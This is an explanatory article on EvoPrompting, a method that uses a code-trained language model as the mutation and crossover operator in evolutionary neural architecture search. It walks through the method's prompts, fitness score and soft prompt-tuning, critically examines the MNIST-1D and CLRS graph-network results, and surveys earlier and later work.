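# EvoPrompting: language models as mutation operators for neural architecture search

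## What is EvoPrompting and how does its search work?

EvoPrompting is a method for designing neural networks automatically through evolutionary search. A language model writes each new network as source code, using the code of earlier networks as input. Chen, Dohan and So introduced the method in *EvoPrompting* (2023). Angelica Chen, of New York University, did the work as a student researcher at Google, where David Dohan and David So then worked. The paper appeared online in February 2023 and later at NeurIPS 2023, a leading machine-learning conference. *EvoPrompt*, which Guo, Wang and colleagues published in September 2023, is a different method that evolves the wording of text prompts.

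A neural network computes its output through layers of simple arithmetic. Its architecture is the number of layers, the operation each one performs and the connections between them. Someone has to choose the architecture before training sets the weights, which are the numbers inside the layers. People have mostly designed architectures by hand, and neural architecture search automates this work. *Neural Architecture Search* (Elsken, Metzen and Hutter, 2018) describes a search program by its search space (the set of designs it can propose), its strategy for exploring that space, and its way of estimating how good a design is. The simplest estimate comes from training the network and measuring its errors on validation data, which are examples not used for training.

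Evolution is one of the oldest search strategies. The program keeps a population of designs and ranks them by a score called fitness. It selects some designs as parents and makes children from them, either by changing one parent (mutation) or by combining several (crossover). It then trains and scores the children, adds them to the population, and repeats the cycle.

The weak point was the list of permitted changes. In *Large-Scale Evolution of Image Classifiers*, Real, Moore and colleagues (2017) evolved networks for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They used eleven mutations, such as inserting a convolution (a layer that slides a small filter across the image) or adding a connection that skips layers. Their best single network reached 94.6% accuracy. DenseNet, a hand-made design of the time, reached 96.7%. The search could not have found DenseNet, because the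 eleven mutations could not produce it.

Widening the search space creates a different problem, which is that many random candidates fail to train. *Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021) used evolution to assemble programs from low-level operations in TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. When random programs were as long as a Transformer, the standard design for language models, 78% of them failed numerically within five minutes of training. The search was workable only because it started from copies of the Transformer.

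EvoPrompting, So's next project with Chen and Dohan, dropped the list of operations. Its designs are Python code, a language model does the mutation and crossover, and the search space is, in principle, every network that Python can express. Older operators flipped random bits or exchanged branches of a program. *Closed-Loop LLM Discovery of Non-Standard Channel Priors in Vision Models* (2026) describes EvoPrompting as replacing these with "code-aware recombination". A model trained on a lot of working code tends to write code that runs, which random edits in a large space fail to do.

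A search can miss a good network even when its search space contains one. Real and colleagues' space included a hand-made Wide ResNet with 96.0% accuracy, but their search found nothing as good. Similarly, a language model gives some probability to almost any string of Python, but a search of 1,600 samples will turn up only the fairly probable ones. Human bias now enters through the code that people have published and the networks that start the search, instead of through a list of mutations.

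### One round of the search

Those starting networks, called seed models, are hand-written designs already known to work. The first of the paper's two experiments uses four, and the second uses nine. The program trains and scores them the same way as their descendants. In the algorithm as written, the seeds serve as parents only in the first round, because the list from which the program picks later parents starts empty and the program adds only children to it.

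To build a prompt, the program picks two parents at random from the current pool. After the first round, the pool holds the ten fittest networks available, and each is equally likely to be picked, regardless of rank. The picks are independent, so one time in ten both parents are the same network, and the children are mutations of that network alone.

The result is a few-shot prompt, an input text that shows a language model a few worked examples before it continues. Each example consists of a parent's metrics followed by its code. After the second example comes a third set of metrics, the target line, with nothing under it but the opening of a class definition. With two invented parents, A and B, the prompt would look like this:

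```
"""Metrics:
{'num_params': '5000', 'val_accuracy': '0.840'}
"""
class Model(nn.Module):
    (code of parent A)

"""Metrics:
{'num_params': '9000', 'val_accuracy': '0.870'}
"""
class Model(nn.Module):
    (code of parent B)

"""Metrics:
{'num_params': '4500', 'val_accuracy': '0.887'}
"""
class Model(nn.Module):
```

The prompt shows two blocks of code, each beneath metrics that describe it, followed by a third set of metrics. A language model is likely to continue this text with code that fits the third set. The prompt relies on this and contains no instructions in English.

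The program computes the target from the parents. The size is 90% of the smaller parent's parameter count, rounded to the nearest hundred, so A's 5,000 parameters give 4,500. The accuracy is 102% of the better parent's, rounded to the nearest tenth of a percent: B's 0.870 times 1.02 is 0.8874, which rounds to 0.887. In this example the two figures come from different parents, and the target therefore describes a network smaller than the small one and more accurate than the accurate one. (The specimen prompt in the paper departs a little from the rule. It shows a parent at 0.865 and a target of 0.880, where the rule gives at least 0.882.)

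A fixed 2% increase in accuracy is harder to achieve as the networks improve. A parent at 60% accuracy needs a child that reduces the error from 40% to 38.8%. At 95%, the error has to fall from 5% to 3.1%, which removes more than a third of the remaining mistakes. Above about 98%, the rule as written produces a target of more than 100%.

The language model then writes 16 continuations of the prompt. The program picks the sampling temperature at random from 0.2, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. This setting controls how readily the model departs from its most likely next word. Low temperatures tend to produce conservative variations, while high ones tend to produce more unusual code and more failures. Chen and colleagues rely on this mixture for variety. They decided against quality-diversity algorithms, which keep the best solution for each combination of chosen traits, because they saw no good way to choose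 traits for all possible neural networks.

Each round uses ten prompts with 16 samples per prompt, which produces 160 children, or 1,600 over ten rounds. That total includes duplicates and programs that fail to train, which receive no score, so the search compares fewer than 1,600 networks.

The language model was a version of PaLM, which Google introduced in 2022. According to Chen and colleagues, it had 62 billion parameters and was trained on 1.3 trillion tokens (word fragments) of conversations, web pages and code, then on 64 billion tokens of Python from the code-sharing site GitHub. Yin, Li and colleagues (2022) describe a model with the same size and token counts in *Natural Language to Code Generation in Interactive Data Science Notebooks*, and Chen and colleagues thank two of that paper's authors, so it is very probably the same model. Yin and colleagues found that it outperformed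 the 540-billion-parameter PaLM-Coder on existing coding benchmarks, which made it strong at Python for early 2023.

### The fitness score and its bias towards small networks

Every child trains for the same number of steps with the same optimizer settings, and the program records the lowest validation error that it reaches along the way. Uniform training keeps the comparison simple, though a design that needs a different learning rate has no chance to show its worth. The fitness is then

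fitness = −(number of parameters × validation error),

so that all scores are negative and those nearer zero are better. The parameter count is in the formula because a network can often gain accuracy merely by growing.

Suppose that one child of A and B has 4,300 parameters and an accuracy of 0.880. Its error is 0.12, so its fitness is −(4,300 × 0.12) = −516. Parent A's fitness is −(5,000 × 0.16) = −800 and parent B's is −(9,000 × 0.13) = −1,170, so the child scores higher than both. The child misses the accuracy target of 0.887, but fitness doesn't depend on the target. B is more accurate than A but scores lower because it has more parameters.

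Because the formula is a product, halving the parameter count is worth exactly as much as halving the error. Followed to its end, this has an absurd consequence. A program with no trainable parameters scores 0, the highest fitness possible, even if it does no better than guess. Chen and colleagues recognised that a search could exploit the score by generating ever smaller networks, and they discard any child whose validation error is not below 0.5. On a task with ten equally common classes, guessing gives an error of about 0.9, so the cutoff removes the empty programs. (Their table of settings labels the cutoff a threshold for test error. That would be a more serious matter, since it would let the test data influence the search, but their description of the method has validation error.)

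The bias toward small networks remains below the cutoff. A network with 100 parameters and an error of 0.49 scores −49, far ahead of the child at −516, even though it is wrong about half the time. A network with 4,300 parameters would need an error of about 0.011, or nearly 99% accuracy, to match −49. Whether a network with only 100 parameters can get under the cutoff depends on the task, and the target line partly offsets the bias because it always gives an accuracy above the better parent's. Chen and colleagues justify the product by saying that it worked best in their case and needed little tuning. Still, fitness may rise during a search because the networks get smaller, without any gain in accuracy, so fitness curves alone are weak evidence of better predictions.

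### Selection and soft prompt-tuning

After scoring, the program picks the ten fittest networks on its running list as the next parents. The list covers all rounds so far, so a child that narrowly missed selection in one round can still become a parent later. Once a network has been a parent, it is permanently removed from the list. This stops one early success from filling every later prompt, but it also means that each parent is available for only one round. Each round fills ten prompts with two parents each, which makes 20 draws from the ten parents. A given parent has about a 12% chance (0.9 to the power of 20) of never being drawn, so on average roughly one of the ten never appears in a prompt. Read literally, the rule would also keep former parents out of the final result, because the algorithm ends by returning the ten fittest networks on the list.

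The last step of the round changes the language model's behaviour through soft prompt-tuning, a technique from Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*. A language model converts each token of its input into a vector, a row of numbers. Soft prompt-tuning places a few extra vectors, which need not correspond to any word, in front of these. Training adjusts only the extra vectors to make the desired output more probable, and the model's own weights stay fixed. The method therefore trains few numbers. For a model with 11 billion parameters, Lester and colleagues count only 20,480 trainable numbers in a soft prompt of five vectors.

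EvoPrompting uses 16 such vectors. After each round except the last, the program trains them on that round's children, making five passes in batches of 16. After the first round, at most 150 children are available (160 minus the ten new parents), which gives about 50 small updates. A full search trains the vectors nine times.

The paper contradicts itself about which children are used to tune the model. According to the caption of its overview figure, all evaluated networks serve as training data, but the method section and the pseudocode leave out those just selected as parents. The pseudocode is the more exact account. It excludes at most ten of up to 160 networks, but they are the best ones. One plausible reason for leaving them out is that they are about to appear in the prompts anyway, and a model tuned on the same code might copy it. However, if a child becomes a parent right after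 its own round and no prompt happens to include it, its code has no influence on the rest of the search.

Chen and colleagues call the language model an "adaptive" operator because of this tuning. In Real and colleagues' search, the worker picked from the same set of mutations at the end as at the beginning. In EvoPrompting, the same two parents and the same target line can yield different children in round eight than in round two, because the soft prompt has changed in between. (The prompts change too, as fitter parents replace weaker ones, but that happens in any evolutionary search.)

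Prompt-tuning is meant to make the operator produce fitter children from round to round, but the training signal is indirect. Soft prompt-tuning, as Lester and colleagues define it, makes the given text more probable and has no term for fitness, so a mediocre child that passed the cutoff counts as much as a good one. Selection affects the soft prompt through the training text, which comes from children of parents that were already fitter than most. In the paper's reruns without tuning, the search found less fit networks, although it was not obvious in advance that some fifty updates on the runners-up would help.

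## Does the evolutionary loop find better networks than prompting alone?

In the paper's first experiment, on the MNIST-1D task, the full loop produced smaller and more accurate networks than prompting alone did with the same number of samples. The task is small enough that Chen and colleagues could repeat the search with parts of the method removed.

MNIST-1D is a smaller alternative to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that researchers have long used to first test new ideas. Greydanus (2020) introduced it in *Scaling down Deep Learning* because almost every network does well on MNIST, which makes it hard to tell good designs from mediocre ones. Each MNIST-1D example has 40 numbers, compared with 784 in an MNIST image. A program makes each example from one of ten templates, which are rows of 12 points that resemble the digits 0 to 9 when plotted as a line. It pads the row with extra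 points, moves the digit to a random position, rescales and tilts it, adds noise with bumps that look a little like digits, and reduces the result to 40 points. The network has to identify the digit, with 4,000 examples for training and 1,000 for testing.

Greydanus tried several standard designs on both datasets, and also on a shuffled MNIST-1D, in which the 40 points of every example appear in the same scrambled order. The test accuracies were:

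| Classifier | MNIST | MNIST-1D | MNIST-1D, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (no hidden layers) | 94% | 32% | 32% |
| Fully connected network | over 99% | 68% | 68% |
| GRU (reads the points one after another) | over 99% | 91% | 57% |
| Convolutional network | over 99% | 94% | 56% |
| Practised human | over 99% | 96% | about 30% |

The designs differ in accuracy by at most about six percentage points on MNIST, but by more than sixty on MNIST-1D. The convolutional network does best there because its filters can recognise a shape wherever it lies in the row. Shuffling the points separates neighbours, and the convolutional network then falls behind the fully connected one. The results of a search on MNIST-1D therefore show clearly which kinds of layer suit the data. However, a hand-made network already reaches 94%, so a search has much more room to reduce size than to raise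 accuracy.

### Four searches with equal numbers of samples

Chen and colleagues set aside 500 of the training examples for validation and trained every network on the other 3,500. Training took 8,000 steps in batches of 128, or about 290 passes over the data, on a single Nvidia P100 graphics processor.

Three of the four seed models are Greydanus's convolutional, GRU and fully connected networks. The fourth is a larger convolutional network that Chen and colleagues designed. Based on a count from their source code, the GRU has about 5,000 parameters, the fully connected network about 15,000 and the larger convolutional network at least 50,000. More than 80% of the larger convolutional network's parameters are in one dense layer, in which every input connects to every unit.

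They compared the full method with three reduced versions, each with the same total number of samples:

| Search | Parents in the prompt | Several rounds | Soft prompt-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | fittest children | yes | yes |
| Without tuning | fittest children | yes | no |
| Random parents | randomly chosen children | yes | yes |
| Naive few-shot prompting | seed models only | no | no |

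Chen and colleagues plotted the number of parameters against the test error for the twenty best networks from each search. The full method's networks lay closest to the origin. According to the paper, many of them were "orders of magnitude smaller" than the networks from the other searches and still had lower test error. The size claim can be true only in comparison with large networks, because the GRU seed has about 5,000 parameters, and a network a hundredth that size would have 50, just enough to connect four features to ten output classes.

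Selecting good parents mattered a great deal. With random parents, fitness levelled off after about 200 children, early in the second round, and the resulting networks were no better than those from naive prompting. This search included soft prompt-tuning, so tuning brought no visible benefit without good parents. Tuning did help when parents were selected for fitness, since the search with selection but no tuning kept improving well past 200 children but ended at a lower fitness than the full method.

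The gap between the full method and naive prompting may have causes other than better parents and tuning. In the loop, the target line at the end of the prompt moves as the parents improve, while in naive prompting it stays one step beyond the seeds. None of the reruns removes the target line, so its share of the gain is unknown. Naive prompting also takes all its samples from pairs of the same four seeds, with many more continuations per prompt. It probably produces more duplicates, so the two methods may train different numbers of networks from the same number of samples. The result also comes from a single language model, a version of PaLM. Researchers later used newer models to test whether evolution adds anything to repeated sampling.

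### How far the curves can be trusted

Training each candidate takes a lot of compute, so a good search should be sample-efficient, meaning that it needs few candidates. Chen and colleagues note that the most open-ended earlier searches evaluated trillions of them. They compared their own searches by plotting the best fitness against the number of children generated so far.

They estimated each point on these curves by drawing 20 children at random, noting the best fitness among them, and repeating this 100 times. The curve therefore tracks the best of a random 20 rather than the best network found so far. Once a search has scored 1,000 children, a random draw of 20 includes the best one only about 2% of the time. The curve rises when typical children get better. Repeated sampling from a fixed prompt would give a roughly flat line, however good its best network was, because its last children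 come from the same distribution as its first. The early plateau with random parents is therefore good evidence that the children stopped improving, but weaker evidence that the search found no better network after the first 200 children.

Resampling the children of one search also cannot measure how much the outcome would vary if the search ran again, because the children are related and one lucky network in the first round can improve every later prompt. Measuring that variation requires repeated searches. Chen and colleagues report none on MNIST-1D, although they write in the abstract that EvoPrompting "consistently finds diverse and high performing models".

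The paper reports its MNIST-1D results only as plots, so it gives no exact figure for the improvement over the seeds. Small differences in accuracy would be hard to distinguish from chance anyway. For a network that is right 94% of the time, the standard error is about 1.1 percentage points on 500 validation examples and about 0.8 on 1,000 test examples. Parameter counts have no such noise, so the reduction in size is better supported than the improvement in accuracy.

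### What the search changed in the networks

Many of the full method's twenty best networks were convolutional. They were narrower and deeper than those from earlier rounds, with smaller strides, less padding and no dense layers. Stride is how far a filter moves at each step, and padding is extra values added at the ends of the row. Chen and colleagues found that these networks consistently beat the wide, shallow ones with dense layers.

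Much of this follows from how parameters are counted. A layer of 32 filters, each three points wide, has 3,104 parameters if the layer below it also has 32 filters. With eight filters in each layer, it has only 200, so fifteen narrow layers have fewer parameters than one wide layer. Removing the dense layer from the largest seed would eliminate most of that network's parameters. A smaller stride preserves more detail and adds computation to a convolution, but no parameters. The fitness score includes parameter count but not computation, so the networks that scored well for their small size may not run faster.

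The averages for each round show that the search did more than shrink its networks, although shrinking them would have been enough to raise the fitness score. In rounds 0 to 2 and 6 to 10, average test error fell while average network size grew. Error and size both fell only in rounds 3 to 5. The plot supports the claim that the last round had the best combination of size and error. Chen and colleagues describe that round's networks as the smallest and most accurate on average, but they cannot have been the smallest if average size rose from round 6 onwards.

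None of these changes required a language model. A programmer could write a short list of mutations that alter the number of filters, add a layer, reduce a stride or delete a dense layer. An evolutionary search with such a list, the same seeds and the same 1,600 candidates would be the natural baseline for EvoPrompting on this task, but Chen and colleagues did not run one. All four of their searches use the same language model, so the experiment tests the loop around the model but not whether the model produces better mutations than a hand-written list. Chen and colleagues also raise the possibility that the model had seen many convolutional networks in its training data.

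### The comparison with standard search methods

In an earlier version of the paper, Chen and colleagues explained that they left out standard methods because those methods need a hand-designed search space, and designing one themselves would have made the comparison unfair. The final version includes one comparison with standard methods, in an appendix, on a search space from other researchers. In *NATS-Bench*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained every network in two fixed search spaces and published the results, so anyone can test a search method by looking up scores.

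Chen and colleagues used the space in which only the sizes of the layers vary. Each design is a list of five numbers, which set the channels (parallel outputs) in each of five layers. Each number has eight possible values, which gives 32,768 designs. The language model wrote strings such as 64:64:64:64:64 instead of Python. The table shows the test accuracy of the networks found for each of three image collections, with the spread after each figure.

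| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-16-120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoPrompting | 93.11% ± 0.90 | 70.39% ± 0.58 | 45.15% ± 0.51 |
| Random search | 93.03% ± 0.25 | 69.72% ± 0.61 | 45.42% ± 0.86 |
| REA (evolution with hand-coded mutations) | 93.22% ± 0.16 | 70.11% ± 0.61 | 45.94% ± 0.92 |
| Channel-wise interpolation (candidates share weights) | 93.40% ± 0.00 | 70.72% ± 0.00 | 47.17% ± 0.00 |

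EvoPrompting was 0.08 points ahead of random search on CIFAR-10 and 0.67 points ahead on CIFAR-100, but 0.27 points behind on ImageNet-16-120. The lead on CIFAR-10 is much smaller than the spread in EvoPrompting's results. EvoPrompting ranked fifth, third and seventh respectively among the eight methods in the full comparison. Chen and colleagues call this competitive, which is fair in that most of the methods score within a point of each other. But random search is a weak baseline. Dong and colleagues averaged 500 runs each of random search and REA, and found that REA clearly beat the other methods that train candidates separately. EvoPrompting finished behind REA on two of the three collections.

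Chen and colleagues reply that the benchmark handicaps their method because a string of five numbers makes no use of what the language model learned from code, and a closed list of designs rules out the novel architectures that an open-ended search might find. Both points are correct. EvoPrompting's usual fitness score and target line may also have handicapped it, because both favour smaller networks. Dong and colleagues observed that larger networks tend to be more accurate in this space and that REA quickly exploits the pattern. Chen and colleagues do not specify in the appendix whether they changed the score or the target line for this test.

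The reply explains the weak result well, but it gives no evidence that EvoPrompting beats standard search when the model can write code. The model did write Python in an open-ended space on MNIST-1D, but Chen and colleagues compared EvoPrompting there only with reduced versions of their own method.

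## Did it find better graph networks for learning algorithms?

On the CLRS benchmark, EvoPrompting's designs beat a strong hand-made graph network by a wide margin on a few tasks. Chen and colleagues report wins on 21 of the 30 tasks, but chance alone could produce about that many, because they count the best of five designs on each task.

Petar Veličković and colleagues introduced the benchmark in *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (2022). It consists of 30 classical algorithms from the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms*, by Cormen, Leiserson, Rivest and Stein, whose initials give the benchmark its name. A network has to learn an algorithm, such as one for sorting a list or finding the shortest path, from examples of it running.

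Every example is a graph, which is a set of nodes with edges between them. In a sorting task, each number is a node, and the answer is a pointer from each number to the one before it in sorted order. For the list 5, 2, 9, the 9 points to the 5, the 5 points to the 2, and the 2 points to itself because it comes first. The examples also include hints, which record the algorithm's intermediate states. The network learns to predict the hints step by step, and each prediction becomes part of the input to the next step.

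The test inputs are larger than the training inputs, so a network that has only learned patterns typical of small graphs tends to fail. Ibarz, Kurin and colleagues (*A Generalist Neural Algorithmic Learner*, 2022) trained their networks on graphs of up to 16 nodes and tested them on graphs of 64 nodes. Accuracy on the larger graphs, called out-of-distribution accuracy, is the usual CLRS score.

### Message passing and triplets

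The networks that Ibarz and colleagues built work by message passing. Each node has a vector of 128 numbers, as does each edge and the graph as a whole. In one step, every node *i* receives a message from every node *j*:

message from *j* to *i* = f(node *i*, node *j*, edge *ij*, graph),

where f is a small neural network. For each position in the message vector, node *i* keeps the largest value that arrives from any node. Another layer then combines these values with the node's own vector to make its new vector. All pairs of nodes share the same f, so the network can run on a graph of any size.

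Triplet-GMPNN, the best network in that work, adds a gate, which controls how much of its old vector each node keeps, and a triplet function, which computes features for groups of three nodes. Together with changes to the training and the data, these additions raised the average CLRS score by more than 20 percentage points over the best earlier result.

For three nodes *a*, *b* and *c*, the standard triplet function adds up seven terms:

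t(*a*, *b*, *c*) = three node terms + three edge terms (*ab*, *ac*, *bc*) + one graph term.

Each term comes from its own linear layer. The function then takes the maximum over all choices of *a*, which leaves one vector for each pair *b*, *c*. The Floyd–Warshall algorithm, which finds the shortest distances between all pairs of nodes, shows why this can help. To check whether going through a node *a* shortens the route from *b* to *c*, the algorithm has to use the edges *ab* and *ac* together.

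### Three searches over one function

In the CLRS experiment, the language model could rewrite only the triplet function. The standard version has 11,448 parameters by a count from the printed code, about 2% of the 531,913 in the full network for one of the tasks. The full network's parameter count therefore changes little from child to child, so the fitness score's bias towards small networks matters much less here than on MNIST-1D.

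Chen and colleagues started from nine seed models. The first is Triplet-GMPNN with its standard triplet function, and the others have hand-made variations of that function. One takes a sum instead of a maximum, for example, one has no graph term, and one multiplies two projections of each input together. (A projection is the output of a layer that turns a long vector into a shorter one.)

Each child model trained for 2,000 steps. The usual number is 10,000, according to *Richer Representations for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning via Auxiliary Reconstruction* (2026), which follows the settings of Ibarz and colleagues. Chen and colleagues had noticed that the accuracies of different designs often diverged by step 2,000, though they describe this evidence as anecdotal.

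They ran separate searches on three tasks: finding articulation points (nodes whose removal would split the graph), the Graham scan (which finds the outer boundary of a set of points) and Kruskal's algorithm (which finds the set of edges with the lowest total weight that connects all nodes). These tasks had shown the most room for improvement in early trials with hand-made designs. The full method again found fitter networks than the reduced versions, although the results varied more than on MNIST-1D.

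The searches ranked children by validation accuracy, which Ibarz and colleagues measure on graphs of 16 nodes. They did not directly reward accuracy on graphs of 64 nodes. Chen and colleagues then tested five of the new designs on all 30 tasks, but they don't say how they chose the five.

### What the five designs compute

The table describes the five designs as they appear in the printed source code. The last column counts the tasks on which a design scored higher than the other four and Triplet-GMPNN.

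| Design | Terms it adds up | Step over node *a* | Change in parameters | Tasks won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConcatRep | nodes, edges, graph, with two projections of each | maximum | +44,056 | 7 |
| Div2Mean | nodes (halved), edges | average | −1,032 | 7 |
| QuadNodeMinMax | nodes | maximum minus minimum | −3,224 or more | 3 |
| MaxMean | nodes, edges | average | −1,032 | 2 |
| TanhExpandTriplets | nodes, edges, graph (added three times) | maximum, then tanh | 0 | 2 |

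ConcatRep clearly recombines earlier designs. The ninth seed passes each input through a single layer and through a two-layer network, then multiplies the two results. ConcatRep has the same two paths, with the same variable names, but joins the results end to end and halves the width of the hidden layer. Its last layer is the plain linear one from the standard design.

Div2Mean and MaxMean are almost the same network. Both drop the graph term and replace the maximum with an average. MaxMean's code still defines a layer for the graph term but never calls it, and the missing 1,032 parameters match that layer's size. Chen and colleagues write that MaxMean takes the maximum of the triplets before averaging, but the code only raises any value below −100 to −100, so the "max" in its name is misleading. Div2Mean also halves the node vectors, which changes the starting point of training but makes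 little difference to what the network can represent, since the next layer can double its weights to compensate.

In these two designs, switching to an average effectively removes the three-node comparison that the triplet function was meant to make. The average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, so the terms for *ab* and *ac* separate. The output for the pair *b*, *c* then depends on the average edge between *b* and the other nodes and the average edge between *c* and the other nodes, but no longer on whether any single node is close to both.

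Chen and colleagues describe QuadNodeMinMax as using groups of four nodes, but its code has only three node positions, and two of its four node terms share a position. It has no edge or graph terms. Subtracting the minimum over *a* from the maximum over *a* cancels every term that doesn't depend on *a*, so every pair of nodes receives the same vector, which measures how widely one set of node features varies across the whole graph.

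TanhExpandTriplets adds the same graph vector three times, an effect the layer's weights could already produce. Its real change is to apply tanh after the maximum, limiting each feature to between −1 and 1.

Three of the five designs therefore compute nothing that depends jointly on three nodes, and they account for 12 of the 21 wins. On those tasks, the search may have helped by removing a part the network didn't need. Div2Mean may also benefit on larger inputs from using an average, which stays on a similar scale when a graph grows from 16 to 64 nodes, while a maximum tends to rise. ConcatRep, which keeps the three-node comparison, won on Floyd–Warshall, where that comparison matches the algorithm.

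### Testing the 21 wins

Chen and colleagues give two scores for Triplet-GMPNN in their full results: a rerun baseline from their own implementation and the baseline published by Ibarz and colleagues. A design has to beat both to count as a win. The table shows nine of the 21 wins, including those on the three tasks used in the searches.

| Task | Best new design | New design | Published baseline | Rerun baseline |
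|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heapsort | ConcatRep | 69.9% ± 4.2 | 31.0% ± 5.8 | 19.5% ± 5.4 |
| Depth-first search | Div2Mean | 68.1% ± 1.4 | 47.8% ± 4.2 | 46.8% ± 3.9 |
| Floyd–Warshall | ConcatRep | 61.4% ± 0.8 | 48.5% ± 1.0 | 49.0% ± 0.5 |
| Quicksort | Div2Mean | 85.2% ± 4.3 | 64.6% ± 5.1 | 84.7% ± 2.7 |
| Bubble sort | ConcatRep | 88.9% ± 2.8 | 67.7% ± 5.5 | 83.2% ± 4.3 |
| Topological sort | TanhExpandTriplets | 88.1% ± 4.7 | 87.3% ± 2.7 | 76.9% ± 5.1 |
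| Articulation points (searched) | QuadNodeMinMax | 93.5% ± 1.8 | 88.3% ± 2.0 | 91.4% ± 1.7 |
| Graham scan (searched) | MaxMean | 93.8% ± 0.9 | 93.6% ± 0.9 | 92.7% ± 2.4 |
| Kruskal (searched) | ConcatRep | 91.5% ± 0.5 | 89.8% ± 0.8 | 90.6% ± 0.3 |

The gains on heapsort, depth-first search and Floyd–Warshall are large against either baseline. The gain on quicksort is 20.6 points over the published score but only 0.5 over the rerun, even though both baselines have the same architecture. The rerun is the fairer comparison because it is more likely to share the new designs' code and training conditions. Chen and colleagues show only the published baseline in the main text, which makes the improvements on quicksort, bubble sort and insertion sort look much larger.

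The best new design for each task scores 80.9% on average across all 30 tasks, compared with 76.0% for the published baseline and 76.5% for the rerun. Heapsort, depth-first search and Floyd–Warshall account for nearly two thirds of the gain over the rerun. The 80.9% depends on choosing the best of five designs for each task by its test score, so picking one design in advance would probably give a lower score.

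The same choice inflates the number of wins. Suppose all five designs were exactly as good as Triplet-GMPNN and the scores differed only by independent random noise of the same size. Each task would then have seven scores, five from the new designs and two from the baseline. The highest would belong to a new design with probability 5/7, which gives about 21 wins in 30 tasks. Against only one baseline score, the expected number of wins is 5/6 of 30, or 25. The actual numbers are 26 against the rerun and 23 against the published baseline.

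This calculation is not in the paper, and its assumptions are only roughly true, because some tasks are much noisier than others and the designs clearly differ on a few of them. But the calculation means that a count of 21 is no evidence of a general improvement. The few large gains are much better evidence, because small random differences would not produce a 39-point lead on heapsort.

Whether a gain is larger than the noise also depends on what the ± figures mean, which Chen and colleagues don't explain. They are probably standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of an average and are smaller than the spread between single runs. *Latent Space Representations of Neural Algorithmic Reasoners* (2023) reports 42.8% on heapsort from five training runs of Triplet-GMPNN, with a standard deviation of 18.85, and mentions that Ibarz and colleagues had used ten runs. Dividing 18.85 by the square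 root of ten gives 6.0, close to the published ±5.8. The match is poor on some other tasks, so this reading is not certain.

On seven of the 21 tasks, the new design's range lies entirely above both baseline ranges: breadth-first search, depth-first search, Dijkstra's algorithm, Floyd–Warshall, heapsort, Kruskal and segments intersect (which tests whether two line segments cross). If the printed errors are standard errors, this is a lenient test. On Kruskal, the gap between the ranges is less than a tenth of a point. On segments intersect, the printed error is 0.00 for both the new design and the rerun, which is hard to believe for networks trained from random starting weights. On breadth-first search, the baseline already scored 99.8%.

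Differences between laboratories can be larger than most of these gains. *Latent Space Representations of Neural Algorithmic Reasoners* reports an average of 68.2% for the same Triplet-GMPNN on articulation points, with a standard deviation of 33.6. Ibarz and colleagues reported 88.3%, and Chen and colleagues measured 91.4%. QuadNodeMinMax's two-point lead over the rerun means little given these differences, but ConcatRep's 69.9% on heapsort is well above all three baseline averages.

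The largest gains came on tasks that the searches never used, while the gains over the rerun on the three searched tasks were between 0.9 and 2.1 points. Chen and colleagues present this as a sign that the designs transfer, but it also makes it harder to credit evolution, since the searches didn't select designs for their performance on heapsort or depth-first search. Testing the eight hand-made variants among the seeds on all 30 tasks would be an obvious control. Several of them already contain the main features of the winning designs, such as a sum in place of the maximum or a missing graph term. Chen and colleagues compare the new designs only with the standard network, so these variants might have done just as well.

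### Later results on CLRS

Later searches with language models use EvoPrompting's CLRS scores as a baseline. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Progressive Knowledge Activation for LLM-Driven Neural Architecture Search*, ran their search on the depth-first search task and reached 83.7% there, compared with Div2Mean's 68.1%. The resulting design averaged 83.9% over all 30 tasks. Its three-point lead over EvoPrompting understates the improvement, because the 83.9% comes from a single design, while EvoPrompting's average uses the best of five.

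They also report that their search was 28 times as efficient because it needed to evaluate 57 candidates, compared with 1,600 for EvoPrompting. This comparison is unfair to EvoPrompting because the 57 excludes proposals that failed the initial checks, while the 1,600 counts every sample. EvoPrompting also never ran a search for the depth-first search task, and its score there came from a design it had found on another task. *GraphIR* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports an even higher average, 89.2%.

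Researchers who design CLRS networks by hand seem to have paid less attention to the five designs. *Richer Representations for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning via Auxiliary Reconstruction* names seven earlier networks as baselines, including Triplet-GMPNN, but none from EvoPrompting. Another baseline, G-ForgetNet from 2024, averages 82.9% according to *FloydNet* (2026). A single network therefore passed EvoPrompting's best-of-five average within about a year.

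Scores have since risen much further. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (November 2026) describes one network with shared weights that averages 97.2% over the 30 tasks at 64 nodes. The network scores 100% on breadth-first search but only 79.6% on depth-first search.

According to *Tackling GNARLy Problems* (2025), a method called Hint-ReLIC reaches 100% on depth-first search using additional hints in which the pointers run in reverse. EvoPrompting's search, which was limited to the triplet function, could not have made that change, because the hints belong to the training data and the language model could edit only the network's code.

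## What came before and after, and do language models now design other models?

Language models now design small neural networks, and a system built on Google's Gemini models has sped up Gemini's own training. Language models do much worse at inventing a new training method without help, according to a test the research group Epoch AI published in October 2026. EvoPrompting was an early example of this work, but not the first.

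### Earlier and parallel work

The idea of using a language model as a mutation operator comes from *Evolution through Large Models*, which Joel Lehman and colleagues published in June 2022. As Chen and colleagues describe it, Lehman's team fine-tuned a language model to write diffs, or lists of changes, for Python programs. The model received one of three fixed messages describing what to change. The programs built Sodaracers, simulated creatures that race across a landscape. To keep the population varied, the team used MAP-Elites, a quality-diversity algorithm. Chen and colleagues later decided against using this kind of algorithm.

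EvoPrompting kept the basic loop but dropped the messages, and it showed the model two parents instead of one.

*Language Model Crossover*, by Elliot Meyerson and colleagues, appeared in February 2023, the same month as EvoPrompting, and also used prompting for crossover. It had a language model combine equations, sentences, image descriptions and Sodaracers. On symbolic regression, the task of finding a formula that fits a set of data points, it performed about as well as the best existing methods. EvoPrompting also used the target line and soft prompt-tuning, and it took on a task that needs much more computation, because scoring a network means training it, while scoring a formula takes one quick calculation.

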